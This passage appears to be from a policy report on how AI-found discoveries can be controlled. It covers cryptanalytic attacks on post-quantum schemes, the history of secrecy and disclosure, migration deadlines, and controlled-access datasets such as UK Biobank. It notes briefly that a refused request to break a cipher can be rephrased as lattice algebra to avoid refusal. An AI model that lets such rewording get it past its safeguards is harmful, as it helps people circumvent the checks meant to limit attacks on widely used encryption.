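Designers normally respond to a better attack by making keys larger. Doubling n from 256 to 512 multiplies an exponential running time by 2²⁵⁶ but the quasi-polynomial running time in the table by only 2¹⁷, or about 131,000. If an attack like this ever became practical, increasing n would add much less security than cryptographers had assumed.

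The standards use n = 256, and the table gives only 2⁶⁴ for that size, which looks alarming. But a result of this kind leaves a constant in the exponent open. Write the cost as

n to the power (c × log₂ n) = 2 to the power (c × (log₂ n)²)

With n = 256, this is 2 to the power 64c, so the amount of computation is 2⁶⁴ if c is 1 and 2¹⁰²⁴ if c is 16. The theorem establishes that such a constant exists for lattices with a given number of components, but somebody still has to work out its size.

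CIRG, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, used AI models to optimise the attack against the real standards and estimate how much computation it would need. Even for the smallest versions, and with assumptions that favour the attacker, it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has 302 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 81. The panel called this scale "galactic", computer scientists' word for algorithms that are better in theory but need too much computation ever to be used. The attack also needs much more computation than older attacks on the same standards, which are already far beyond practical reach. One reason is that its advantage appears as n grows, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding components.

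Anthropic also published its proofs in Lean, but according to Martin, only AI models have compared the formal statements with the papers, so the usual doubt remains about whether the statements mean what people think they mean. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, adds that a verified proof does not necessarily establish the security implications people attribute to it. Lean could confirm how the running time grows, but CIRG's separate estimate was needed to show that the standards were not in danger. NIST (2026) said three days later that it remained confident in them.

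Without machine checking, cryptographers can only settle such claims by reading. In 2024 a paper announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. Schneier on Security's *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* (2024) described it as untested because it was a quantum algorithm, and readers found a fatal error within days. Simon's *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) then announced another algorithm, which would threaten even lattices without special structure. CIRG's November assessment describes evidence for the security of those lattices, so the panel probably had not accepted Simon's result.

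### A machine that nobody has

Anyone can download the paper on the lattice attack, but there is a physical barrier to carrying out the attack, which would take a quantum computer beyond anything engineers can build. A cryptographer at MIT said the computer would have to be larger than the Earth, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026).

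If somebody improved the attack until a very large quantum computer could run it, that computer would be a fairly good chokepoint. Attackers would need one, since Anthropic found no improvement in attacks on these lattices by ordinary computers. Such machines would also be scarce and probably hard to hide, and their few owners could refuse to rent them out.

Reasoning can erode this barrier too, even without access to a quantum computer. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack in the near future, though nobody knows whether they can improve it enough to matter. Better algorithms can also reduce the size of the quantum computer an attack requires. Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, had language models propose quantum circuits while a separate program verified and scored them. In seven of eight tasks, the new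 circuits needed both fewer qubits, the units of quantum memory, and fewer of the most resource-intensive operations than the best previous designs. The eighth task produced a new way to compute modular inverses, a demanding step in quantum attacks on the elliptic-curve cryptography now in use.

SIKE had no such barrier. It was another candidate in NIST's post-quantum programme, and in 2022 researchers working without AI broke it completely with a program that took about an hour on a laptop. If banks had already been using SIKE, anyone who read the paper could have decrypted their customers' messages in about an hour. Nobody could have stopped readers from running the attack, because access to laptops can't be controlled.

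### Searching as defence

Many cryptographers would say that the way to avoid another SIKE is to search for weaknesses harder and earlier. NIST publishes its candidates so that people will attack them before anyone depends on them, and HAWK failed during that review, when a failure does little harm.

A search for attacks can also increase confidence in the schemes it fails to break. Three of Anthropic's four November papers strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices, which are slower to use but give an attacker less to exploit. Anthropic also told CIRG that it had found no better attack on them, quantum or otherwise. The panel treats the papers and the failed search together as meaningful evidence that mainstream systems of this type will resist quantum computers. NIST and its users therefore learned in the same week that one family of schemes is a little less trustworthy than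 they had thought and that another is more trustworthy.

A rough calculation shows how much a failed search is worth. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a scheme has a serious flaw, and that a strong model would find such a flaw 60% of the time. If the model searches and finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 4.3%

The 60% matters a great deal here, and outsiders can estimate it only if they know how much effort went into the model's attempts. So CIRG asks AI companies to report which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each, as well as their successes.

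Green thinks the timing is lucky, because much of the world is choosing new public-key schemes anyway. Such schemes rest on a few neatly structured mathematical problems that too few people have studied, so AI may well find more weaknesses in them. Symmetric ciphers like AES, in which both sides share one key, are messy by design, and Green expects them to hold up better.

The defensive argument is strongest before people deploy a scheme. Afterwards, defenders have to replace it in every device, while an attacker needs only one they missed. Replacement also doesn't protect messages that attackers have already intercepted and stored, some of which will still be sensitive in ten years. This is why findings that OpenAI and Anthropic have not published worry people more than the lattice papers do. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that these unpublished findings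 prompted an official warning that same week.

### Which lever reaches which step

| Step | What it needs | Lever that could reach it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | A strong model and perhaps $100,000 | The developer's control over access | Other models and people may find the same attack |
| Verifying an attack that runs | A test key and a few hours | None | |
| Verifying an attack on paper | Weeks of expert attention, or a formal proof | None worth using | Delay would mostly hurt defenders |
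| Running it | The attack cost, and sometimes data from the victim | Limits on hardware, for some attacks | Better ideas reduce the cost |

Restricting access to the model is the only control that has much effect on the first step. A lack of expertise did not stop the operators of either main attack, and limits on chips would hardly affect a $100,000 project. A developer can refuse a request to break a named cipher, but the same request phrased as a question about the symmetries of a lattice looks like ordinary algebra. Even a successful refusal delays the finding only until an open-weight model can make it, or for less time if human cryptographers are already close.

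At the last step, the victim has some control over attacks that need data, because they can replace their key before an attacker has collected enough encrypted messages, although collecting 17 gigabytes from a busy server would not take long.

Limits on ordinary computers matter only for attacks that take roughly 2⁶⁰ to 2⁸⁵ steps. Almost anyone with a little money can run an attack that takes far fewer, and almost no one can run one that takes far more. For comparison, $100,000 can buy 40,000 H100-hours, or about 2⁷⁷ elementary operations, and the EU's threshold for training runs is about 2⁸³. The true range is probably somewhat lower, because one step of an attack can take many elementary operations and AI chips may be poorly suited to it.

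The new attacks all fall outside this range, with those on HAWK-256, 13-round LEA and SIKE well below it and those on 7-round AES and the lattice standards above it. The old attack on HAWK-256, at 2⁶⁴ operations, was inside it. A government that controlled enough computers could have decided who could run that attack, until a better idea reduced it to 2³⁸ operations.

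## Secrecy, disclosure and preparation when a finding cannot be prevented

Limits on chips and models may delay the discovery of an attack on a cipher, but they probably can't prevent it for long. Whoever finds an attack can keep it secret, or warn the people it endangers before publishing it. People who rely on the cipher can prepare to replace it. Governments tried secrecy first, and in cryptography they tried to impose it on researchers who had never worked for them.

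### Secrecy orders and voluntary review

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office can forbid an inventor from disclosing an invention if a defence agency believes that publication would harm national security. In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order after applying for a patent on an encryption device. He could have gone to prison for up to two years for discussing his own work. At about the same time, Carl Nicolai and three other inventors in Seattle received an order covering the Phasorphone, a cheap voice scrambler. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes codes for the US government and breaks those of other countries, had requested both orders. Officials lifted Davida's order in June, after his university protested publicly, and Nicolai's in October.

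The law applied only to people who wanted patents, and a mathematician can mail a paper to colleagues without one. In 1977 the inventors of RSA offered their paper to any reader of *Scientific American* who sent a stamped envelope, and thousands did.

The NSA then tried persuasion. At its request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, which in 1981 recommended a voluntary system of review. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for a paper to be changed or withheld, but the authors could publish it anyway. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

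This system can keep a paper secret only if everyone with a copy cooperates. In 1989, Xerox submitted a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle describing two new ciphers, and the NSA asked the company not to publish it. Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. But one of the paper's reviewers had passed a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who had not agreed to keep it secret and posted it on the internet.

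### Encryption as a munition

The government also used export law. It listed encryption as a munition, so anyone exporting it needed a licence. In the early 1990s companies could easily get approval to export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, few enough that in 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke one in eight days with about 120 ordinary workstations.

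Officials had trouble applying a law about weapons to encryption code, which people could print. The State Department let the engineer Philip Karn export a textbook containing the source code of several ciphers, but refused a licence for a disk with the same code. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996. Supporters later exported a new version of PGP legally as printed books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into computers.

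Large firms obeyed the export rules and for years shipped weakened encryption to foreign customers. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, so the rules worked moderately well on products, although they hardly affected what foreign cryptographers knew. The rules also harmed security in the long term. In 2015 researchers found that many web servers still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

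The rules also led to a dispute about free speech. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written Snuffle, a short program that turned a hash function into a cipher. The rules controlled ciphers but not hash functions. The State Department told him that he would have to register as an arms dealer and get a licence to publish the program internationally. He sued, and in *Bernstein v. United States* a federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful restraint on it. An appeals court agreed in 1999 by two votes to one.

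The case ended in 2003 without a binding ruling, although people often cite it as having settled the matter. The appeals court had withdrawn its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code but did not decide whether the export rules were lawful. An American ban on publishing attacks on ciphers would face a serious constitutional challenge, with an uncertain outcome.

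### Information that is secret from birth

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set a stricter rule for information about the design and manufacture of atomic weapons, which it called "restricted data". A secrecy order takes effect only when an official issues it, but restricted data is classified from the moment it exists, even if its author never had access to a government secret.

The main test came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked out the design from unclassified documents, interviews and visits to weapons plants. A judge blocked publication in March. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, containing much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and the magazine published the article that autumn.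 No higher court ruled on whether the law could constitutionally silence people who had worked out the secret themselves.

The injunction lasted about six months. After it failed, readers of the article still couldn't build a hydrogen bomb because they had no plutonium or enriched uranium. Someone who read a leaked attack like the one on SIKE would need no such scarce materials to use it.

A born-secret rule for cryptanalysis would also be hard to apply. Officials can usually recognise a bomb design, but they would hardly have known to classify the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis before anyone had used it against a cipher.

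### How long a secret lasts

A few secrets in cryptography have become public, so it is possible to measure how long they lasted before outsiders found the same thing.

| Finding | Discovery in secret | Public rediscovery | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | James Ellis, GCHQ, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 6 years |
| A practical method, now called RSA | Clifford Cocks, GCHQ, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | About 4 years |
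| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | About 16 years |

Public-key encryption lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a shared key. Ellis, at Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, realised this was possible, and his colleague Cocks found a way to do it. GCHQ kept both discoveries secret until 1997, two decades after the method had become public knowledge.

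In differential cryptanalysis, an attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the encrypted versions differ. Some differences appear more often than they would by chance, and these reveal parts of the key. IBM's researchers found the technique while designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the United States adopted in 1977. They strengthened DES against it and, after discussions with the NSA, kept their reasons for the design secret. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in 1994 that publishing those reasons would have revealed a powerful technique that worked against many other ciphers.

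This secret protected users of DES, who benefited from the discovery without knowing about it, but it harmed others. Japanese designers who did not know about differential cryptanalysis published a cipher called FEAL in 1987, and it turned out to be very weak against the technique.

The table is a small and biased sample. It includes only secrets that somebody eventually admitted to, so a discovery that an agency has hidden for fifty years would be missing. The dates are those of publication, and a foreign intelligence service may have secretly found the same thing earlier.

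### Whether AI shortens the interval

Suppose a group of researchers would take 16 years on average to find a particular attack, with the same chance of success every year. Ten such groups working independently would take 1.6 years on average to produce the first success. Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for so long partly because few people outside intelligence agencies and a handful of companies studied ciphers in the 1970s. AI agents make many more searches affordable. The search that broke HAWK cost about $100,000, and the cost of a given level of ability has been falling about 13-fold a year.

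Recent results also suggest short intervals between similar discoveries. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models independently disproved the exponential time hypothesis in the same month, and a human reached results similar to the HAWK attack within a week of its publication. For a secret held by one AI company, it probably matters most how soon another model can make the same discovery. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, which gives a rough idea of how long that could take.

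But an equally capable model does not find an attack until somebody asks it to look in the right place and keeps asking, as an Anthropic researcher had to do with AES. A weakness might therefore stay secret even after other models become able to find it. Announcing that the weakness exists removes some of this protection, because people then know that a search may succeed.

Shorter intervals also change what secrecy can achieve. IBM's 16 years of secrecy gave DES time to come into wide use and begin to go out of date. Six months of secrecy can give defenders a head start, but they have to be ready to use it.

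### Advance notice

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a weakness tells the people who can fix it and publishes later. Software researchers do this routinely. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a company 90 days to repair a flaw. Without a deadline, a company could delay publication forever and would have less reason to hurry.

Anthropic shared its attack on HAWK privately in June 2026 and published it on July 28, which gave HAWK's designers four to eight weeks' notice. Nobody had deployed the scheme, so they had no users to protect and needed the time mainly to understand the attack and decide what to do. They withdrew HAWK the day after publication.

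Anthropic shared the lattice papers with several members of CIRG on November 16, two weeks before publishing them on November 30, and also told the US government in advance. CIRG could therefore publish its assessment on the same day as the papers, so that readers who heard about a new attack on the post-quantum standards could immediately see that it was far from practical. Without notice, cryptographers may need days to work out whether an attack should worry them.

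Two weeks was enough because nobody had to replace anything first. Coordinated disclosure works less well for a cipher that is already in wide use. A company can usually repair its own program, but thousands of companies, as well as governments and volunteers, build the same cipher into their products. Telling all of them privately would amount to publishing the attack, while telling only a few would give them an advantage and leave everyone else exposed.

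### The undisclosed discoveries of December 2026

This problem arose in practice on December 2, 2026, when the NSA told operators of national security systems (the most sensitive American government and military networks) to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography currently in use. In a joint statement that day with the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the NSA said these advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

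None of the agencies named the affected algorithms. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods that the government had not approved, some of which protect websites, sign software or secure cryptocurrencies. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the guidance did not describe any of these methods as broken. For systems that could not yet switch, the NSA suggested temporarily using larger versions of older algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys.

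Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the call that evening. ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports that Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, wrote that the company had been briefed on something important and could not yet give all the details. In Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, said that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

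On Thursday Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the warning concerned a new and valid discovery about algorithms in use now, other than those in Anthropic's lattice papers. Many people had assumed it was about those papers, published two days earlier. Whitehouse declined to name the algorithms or to say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

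The *Financial Times* reported the same day that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had prompted the warning. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, the companies confirmed this on Saturday, December 5. They said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software update that kept the same algorithm would presumably not remove them. They do not affect the post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

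The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses as each other. If they had, that would be strong evidence that such weaknesses now stay secret for months at most.

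By then the partial disclosure had also caused trouble. Rumours had already been circulating that AI was about to solve P versus NP, a computer science problem with large implications for encryption. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the prices of bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply, cybersecurity shares rose sharply, and even experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was. One American official told people they did not need to hoard food.

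### Withholding the details or publishing them

The best argument for withholding the details is that defenders can do most of what they need to without them. An organisation that moves to the post-quantum standards stops using the weak algorithms, even if it never learns which ones were weak. Users of DES benefited in the same way. Attackers gain much more from the details, because a working method can save them months of searching or show that a search is worth starting. The companies can always publish later, but they can't undo publication.

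Secrecy is also more likely to work here than it was in 1978, when the government was trying to silence professors who wanted to publish. In 2026 the discoverers agreed to keep quiet, employed the few people who knew the methods, and controlled the models that had found those methods.

One argument for publishing is that organisations that can't replace all their algorithms at once need to know which to replace first. A hospital may use one algorithm to protect patient records and another to check software updates. If it doesn't know which is weak, it can't decide which replacement is more urgent. It also can't tell whether a longer key would help, because that depends on how quickly the attack's running time grows with key size. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government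 has said whether the discoveries merely weaken the mathematical assumptions or break the algorithms completely. Without that information, people speculated, and some feared that banks were days from disaster.

Outsiders also have to take the finding on trust. Whitehouse's confirmation helps, but independent cryptographers can't look for errors, test whether the technique extends to other schemes, or design replacements that resist it. As with FEAL, someone may be designing a new scheme with the same weakness.

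The people deciding have interests too. The NSA both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, so it could benefit from a weakness that other countries have not repaired. That doesn't mean it is delaying for this reason, and its public advice to migrate would eventually make the weakness useless. Allies such as Britain received a classified briefing, while other governments may know only what they read in the newspapers.

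Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, supports delaying disclosure when people need time to assess and repair deployed systems (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). But she opposes slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic cited her essay in their statement. Her argument fits what happened to earlier secrets, even though all three have a stake in it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the two AI companies would rather not have their research restricted.

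The companies could name the affected algorithms while keeping the methods secret. Organisations could then repair the right systems first, though attackers would also know where to search. This seems reasonable once the most important systems have migrated, and perhaps sooner if others seem close to rediscovering the methods. Withholding the methods temporarily is easier to defend than withholding them indefinitely, and a publication date, which the companies' statement did not include, would reassure people that the delay is to allow time for migration.

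OpenAI and Anthropic also said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards could delay rediscovery by anyone who relies on those models. They could also hinder honest cryptographers who want to test the same cryptographic systems, unless the companies give them separate access.

### Ciphers that can be replaced

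Preparation doesn't depend on secrecy, and it also works against attacks defenders haven't been told about, including those that foreign agencies may already have. The simplest form is cryptographic agility, which Sabin (2026) describes in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* as the ability to swap out algorithms quickly when somebody finds a mathematical shortcut.

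An agile program calls a separate component for encryption instead of having one cipher written into every part of its code, and each message carries a label naming the algorithm that protected it. To change ciphers, engineers add the new one to that component, let both sides of a connection prefer it, and then switch off the old one. The last step is necessary because old options left on can be exploited, as happened in 2015 with export-grade keys on web servers.

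Agility is hardest in hardware. Some equipment keeps the same built-in protection for its whole working life, so a satellite or an industrial controller may have to be replaced rather than updated. The NSA therefore wants buyers to demand post-quantum protection at the time of purchase. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, notes that the agency's rules for national security systems set a deadline of January 1, 2027 for new purchases.

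A hybrid protects data even before anyone knows that a replacement is necessary. Two computers agree on one secret, k₁, using an established scheme and on another, k₂, using a post-quantum scheme. They then feed both into a hash function H to make the key that encrypts their messages:

K = H(k₁, k₂)

An attacker who breaks only one scheme learns one of the two inputs and can't compute K. If each scheme had a 5% chance of failing within ten years, and the failures were independent, the chance that both failed would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.

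In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested such a hybrid on real web connections, combining an elliptic-curve scheme with SIKE, the candidate that researchers broke in 2022. After the break, the elliptic-curve scheme still protected the recorded connections.

However, the two schemes may not fail independently, since one very capable model could attack both. Most hybrids in use combine the lattice standard ML-KEM with an elliptic curve. If elliptic curves are among the unnamed algorithms in the December discoveries, these hybrids may in effect rely on ML-KEM alone. CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and designing systems so that either one can be replaced quickly. It also urges NIST to standardise more kinds of public-key scheme, even less efficient ones, because the ability to switch quickly is of little use without a good alternative.

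### Deadlines for migration

Governments had set deadlines before December for replacing RSA and elliptic curves because they expected quantum computers to break both eventually. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that gave American agencies until 2035 to finish, with earlier deadlines for important systems.

| Who | What has to move | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Their own systems | First half of 2027, with critical systems earlier |
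| Google | Its recommended date for migration | 2029 |
| British organisations | Highest-priority systems | End of 2030 |
| US government | Key agreement in high-value and high-impact systems | 2030 |
| US government | Digital signatures in the same systems | 2031 |
| US government | Remaining agency systems | 2035 |

Britain has not changed its timetable, although Whitehouse said that organisations should stop treating the dates as optional. He estimated that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and people whose devices update automatically will get it without doing anything. The remaining systems are likely to be harder to upgrade, since they include old equipment and software that nobody maintains.

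Whether these dates are early enough depends on how long the December discoveries stay secret. If rediscovery takes T years on average and is equally likely at any time, the chance that a secret survives for t years is

e^(−t/T)

| Average time to rediscovery | Still secret in mid-2027 | Still secret at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 years, as with differential cryptanalysis | 96% | 78% |
| 4 years, as with RSA | 86% | 37% |
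| 6 months, if other AI models find it | 31% | 0.03% |

These figures ignore leaks and count from December 2026, although the companies made the discoveries somewhat earlier. Rediscovery also may not lead immediately to an attack, because running the method may take resources that few people have. But if AI has reduced the average time to rediscovery to around six months, the government deadlines are years too late to rely on secrecy. Even the companies, working to their own deadline, would probably finish after somebody else had found the weakness.

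### Messages already recorded

A new cipher protects only what people send after they adopt it. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they can. Someone who recorded a message in 2026 will still have it in 2036, and the sender can't re-encrypt that copy with something stronger.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple way to express the risk. Let x be the number of years for which data must stay secret, y the number of years until migration is complete, and z the number of years until an attacker can break the old cipher. Some data will be exposed too early if

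x + y > z

Suppose a clinic's records must stay private for ten years, its migration to a new cipher takes four years, and an attack on the old one becomes practical in six. The clinic sends its last record under the old cipher in year 4. That record should stay private until year 14, but an attacker who has stored it can read it in year 6. Finishing the migration in one year would protect everything sent in the next three years, but the attacker could still read records sent today four years before their required privacy ends.

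Digital signatures are easier to protect after a scheme is broken. A forged signature is useful only if somebody still accepts the old scheme, so people can defend themselves by refusing it, although they may first have to re-sign long-lived documents. This is a good reason to replace key agreement before signatures, as the American deadlines do.

Encrypted messages that an adversary has recorded can remain a danger to the sender for decades. During the Second World War, Soviet officials encrypted telegrams with pages of random numbers that were secure only if used once, but they reused some of the pages. American codebreakers had stored the telegrams and worked on them until 1980, in a project called Venona. The Soviet Union could issue new pages, but it could not protect the telegrams it had already sent. In 1949, those telegrams helped identify Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed the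 design of the atomic bomb to the Soviet Union.

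## Analysis of existing data: control through access to datasets

Old scientific measurements can yield new information decades after they were recorded, as the stored Soviet telegrams did. An analyst needs only a computer and a copy of the data, so anyone who holds all the copies can decide who does the research and for what purpose. Nobody has this control over published mathematics or public data, which include many DNA sequences.

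### New conclusions from old measurements

Measurements often contain more than the people who made them were looking for. One example is CRISPR, the bacterial system behind much of today's gene editing. In 1987 Japanese researchers sequencing a gene in the gut bacterium *E. coli* noticed a stretch of repeated DNA beside it that they couldn't explain. By 2005 public databases held far more genomes, and three groups used them to look up the short sequences between the repeats. Many of these matched the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers suggested that bacteria keep DNA from past invaders as a form of immunity.

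This new idea came largely from old data, but the matches didn't prove it. In 2007 scientists at the food company Danisco exposed yogurt bacteria to viruses and found that the survivors had added pieces of viral DNA between the repeats in their own DNA. When the scientists inserted or removed such pieces, the bacteria gained or lost resistance.

Researchers with better methods can also find more in the same archive. According to the Innovative Genomics Institute, biologists usually look for new CRISPR enzymes by searching for proteins with sequences similar to known ones. Distantly related proteins may have similar shapes even when their sequences have little in common. Jennifer Doudna's laboratory combined protein structures from AlphaFold2 with older software and found previously unidentified Cas13 enzymes.

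### The enzyme system that Claude found

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a similar discovery by AI agents. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says its scientists gave only high-level direction. About 950 agents spent 21 hours on the search. If all of them ran throughout, a single agent would have needed more than two years to do the same work. The agents went through more than 200,000 genetic sequences, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026).

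The system, called ART, occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. According to ABC Color's *Anthropic presenta un nuevo sistema enzimático descubierto con ayuda de su IA* (2026), it may be programmable, meaning that researchers could direct it at a target of their choice, as they do with CRISPR. But in early October nobody knew what it did, and Anthropic was trying to find out in its own laboratory.

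Other researchers said they had been studying the same structures since 2022. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called ART "essentially the same finding" as the Copenhagen team's unpublished work, according to Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). The team had shared that work with Claude. Mestre did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying, but suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biologists cannot see them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

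No data holder could have stopped the agents' search, whether or not they had help. If the agents found ART independently, the Copenhagen team's four years of silence had not prevented others from finding it, because the DNA was in databases that others could search. If they had help, the search is less impressive as a feat of AI.

Large searches also turn up patterns that mean nothing. Suppose a certain arrangement of repeats appears by chance in one sequence in a thousand. A search of 200,000 sequences would then find about 200 examples, even if none of them had any function.

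A second archive can sometimes provide the fresh test. If a gene variant seems to raise the risk of heart disease in British data, researchers can check whether it does so in Finnish data that wasn't used in the original search. But no archive is likely to record what an unfamiliar enzyme does in a living cell, and sometimes the organism it came from isn't recorded either. Christine Pourcel, a microbiologist at Paris-Saclay University, raised this second problem about an earlier database search for CRISPR systems, in a story reposted by Portside. The data included genome fragments that nobody had linked to a specific organism, which makes the roles of some of the new systems hard to study.

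Whoever controls a laboratory can still affect what happens after the search. Laboratories are a weak chokepoint for most enzymes, since thousands of them can make and test a protein. Data holders have more influence where the data are scarce, as with the health records of half a million people.

### How controlled access works

Holders of controlled-access datasets release them only to approved users, under conditions. UK Biobank, a charity, runs one of the largest collections. It recruited 500,000 British volunteers between 2006 and 2010 and has since collected their genomes, health records, body measurements and, for some, brain scans. Its access rules have five main steps, set out in a report by its oversight committee (UK Biobank, 2026).

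1. **Application.** An institution has to show a record of health research and operate from a country that is not under British, American or EU sanctions. Staff also check the background of each researcher.
2. **Approval of a purpose.** The applicants describe their project, list the data they need and confirm that the research concerns health and is in the public interest. Difficult cases can go to ethics advisers or a panel of participants. The institution then signs a contract that forbids it to sell the data or pass them on.
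3. **Work in a secure environment.** Researchers send their programs to the data instead of downloading the data to their own computers. UK Biobank opened a cloud platform for this to all its researchers in 2021.
4. **Checks on what leaves.** A person or a program inspects each file before the researcher can take it away. A table of averages may leave, but a table with one row for each participant may not.
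5. **Penalties.** The data holder can suspend a researcher or ban a whole institution. Some misuse of personal data is also a crime in Britain.

Names and addresses never reach researchers. UK Biobank replaces them with codes and keeps the key to itself, a practice called pseudonymisation.

UK Biobank lacked most of the fourth step until 2026. From 2012 to mid-2024 it let researchers on more than 4,000 projects download participants' records, which was normal at the time. It then moved nearly everyone to the platform and blocked downloads of the original files. But researchers could still download their own results, and nobody checked whether those results contained participants' records.

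### The UK Biobank listings

On April 14, 2026, an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, told UK Biobank that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a marketplace owned by Alibaba. Its staff reviewed more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or summary statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer individual records. One of these described data on all 500,000 participants.

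Investigators traced the three listings to Chinese hospitals with approved projects. In two cases, the lead researcher said someone not registered on the project had used a colleague's account. UK Biobank had not fully explained the third case by June. It believes nobody bought the data, but it relied heavily on what the hospitals said and could verify little of it.

The sellers had apparently altered the files to pass as research results, then exported them from the platform. UK Biobank's own monitoring missed the listings, and an independent expert concluded that without the tip-off, UK Biobank might never have known about the sale. A data holder can therefore fail to meet the visibility condition for a chokepoint even when every user has an account and a contract.

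UK Biobank banned the hospitals and closed the platform to everyone on April 23. It decided to keep the platform closed until it could check outgoing files. It estimates that checking them by hand at its usual scale would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it is also buying an automated system, which it expects to finish in 2027. Its other new measures include a limit on the size of exported files, according to PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean*.

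In July Britain's Department of Health and Social Care published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), guidance on how data holders should give approved users access to human genomes. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported in November that UK Biobank will reopen in stages, with closer checks on researchers' identities and on how well their institutions manage data. UK Biobank also plans more active monitoring and tougher sanctions. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites users to a session on December 16 about what they can take off the platform.

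### The National Institutes of Health

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of basic biomedical research, runs a similar system for data from many separate studies. Its main archive for linked genetic and health data, dbGaP, opened in 2007. In the archive's first seven years or so, NIH gave 2,221 investigators access to data from 304 studies, which led to 924 publications. Committees of NIH employees compare each proposed use with what participants agreed to and decide whether to grant access.

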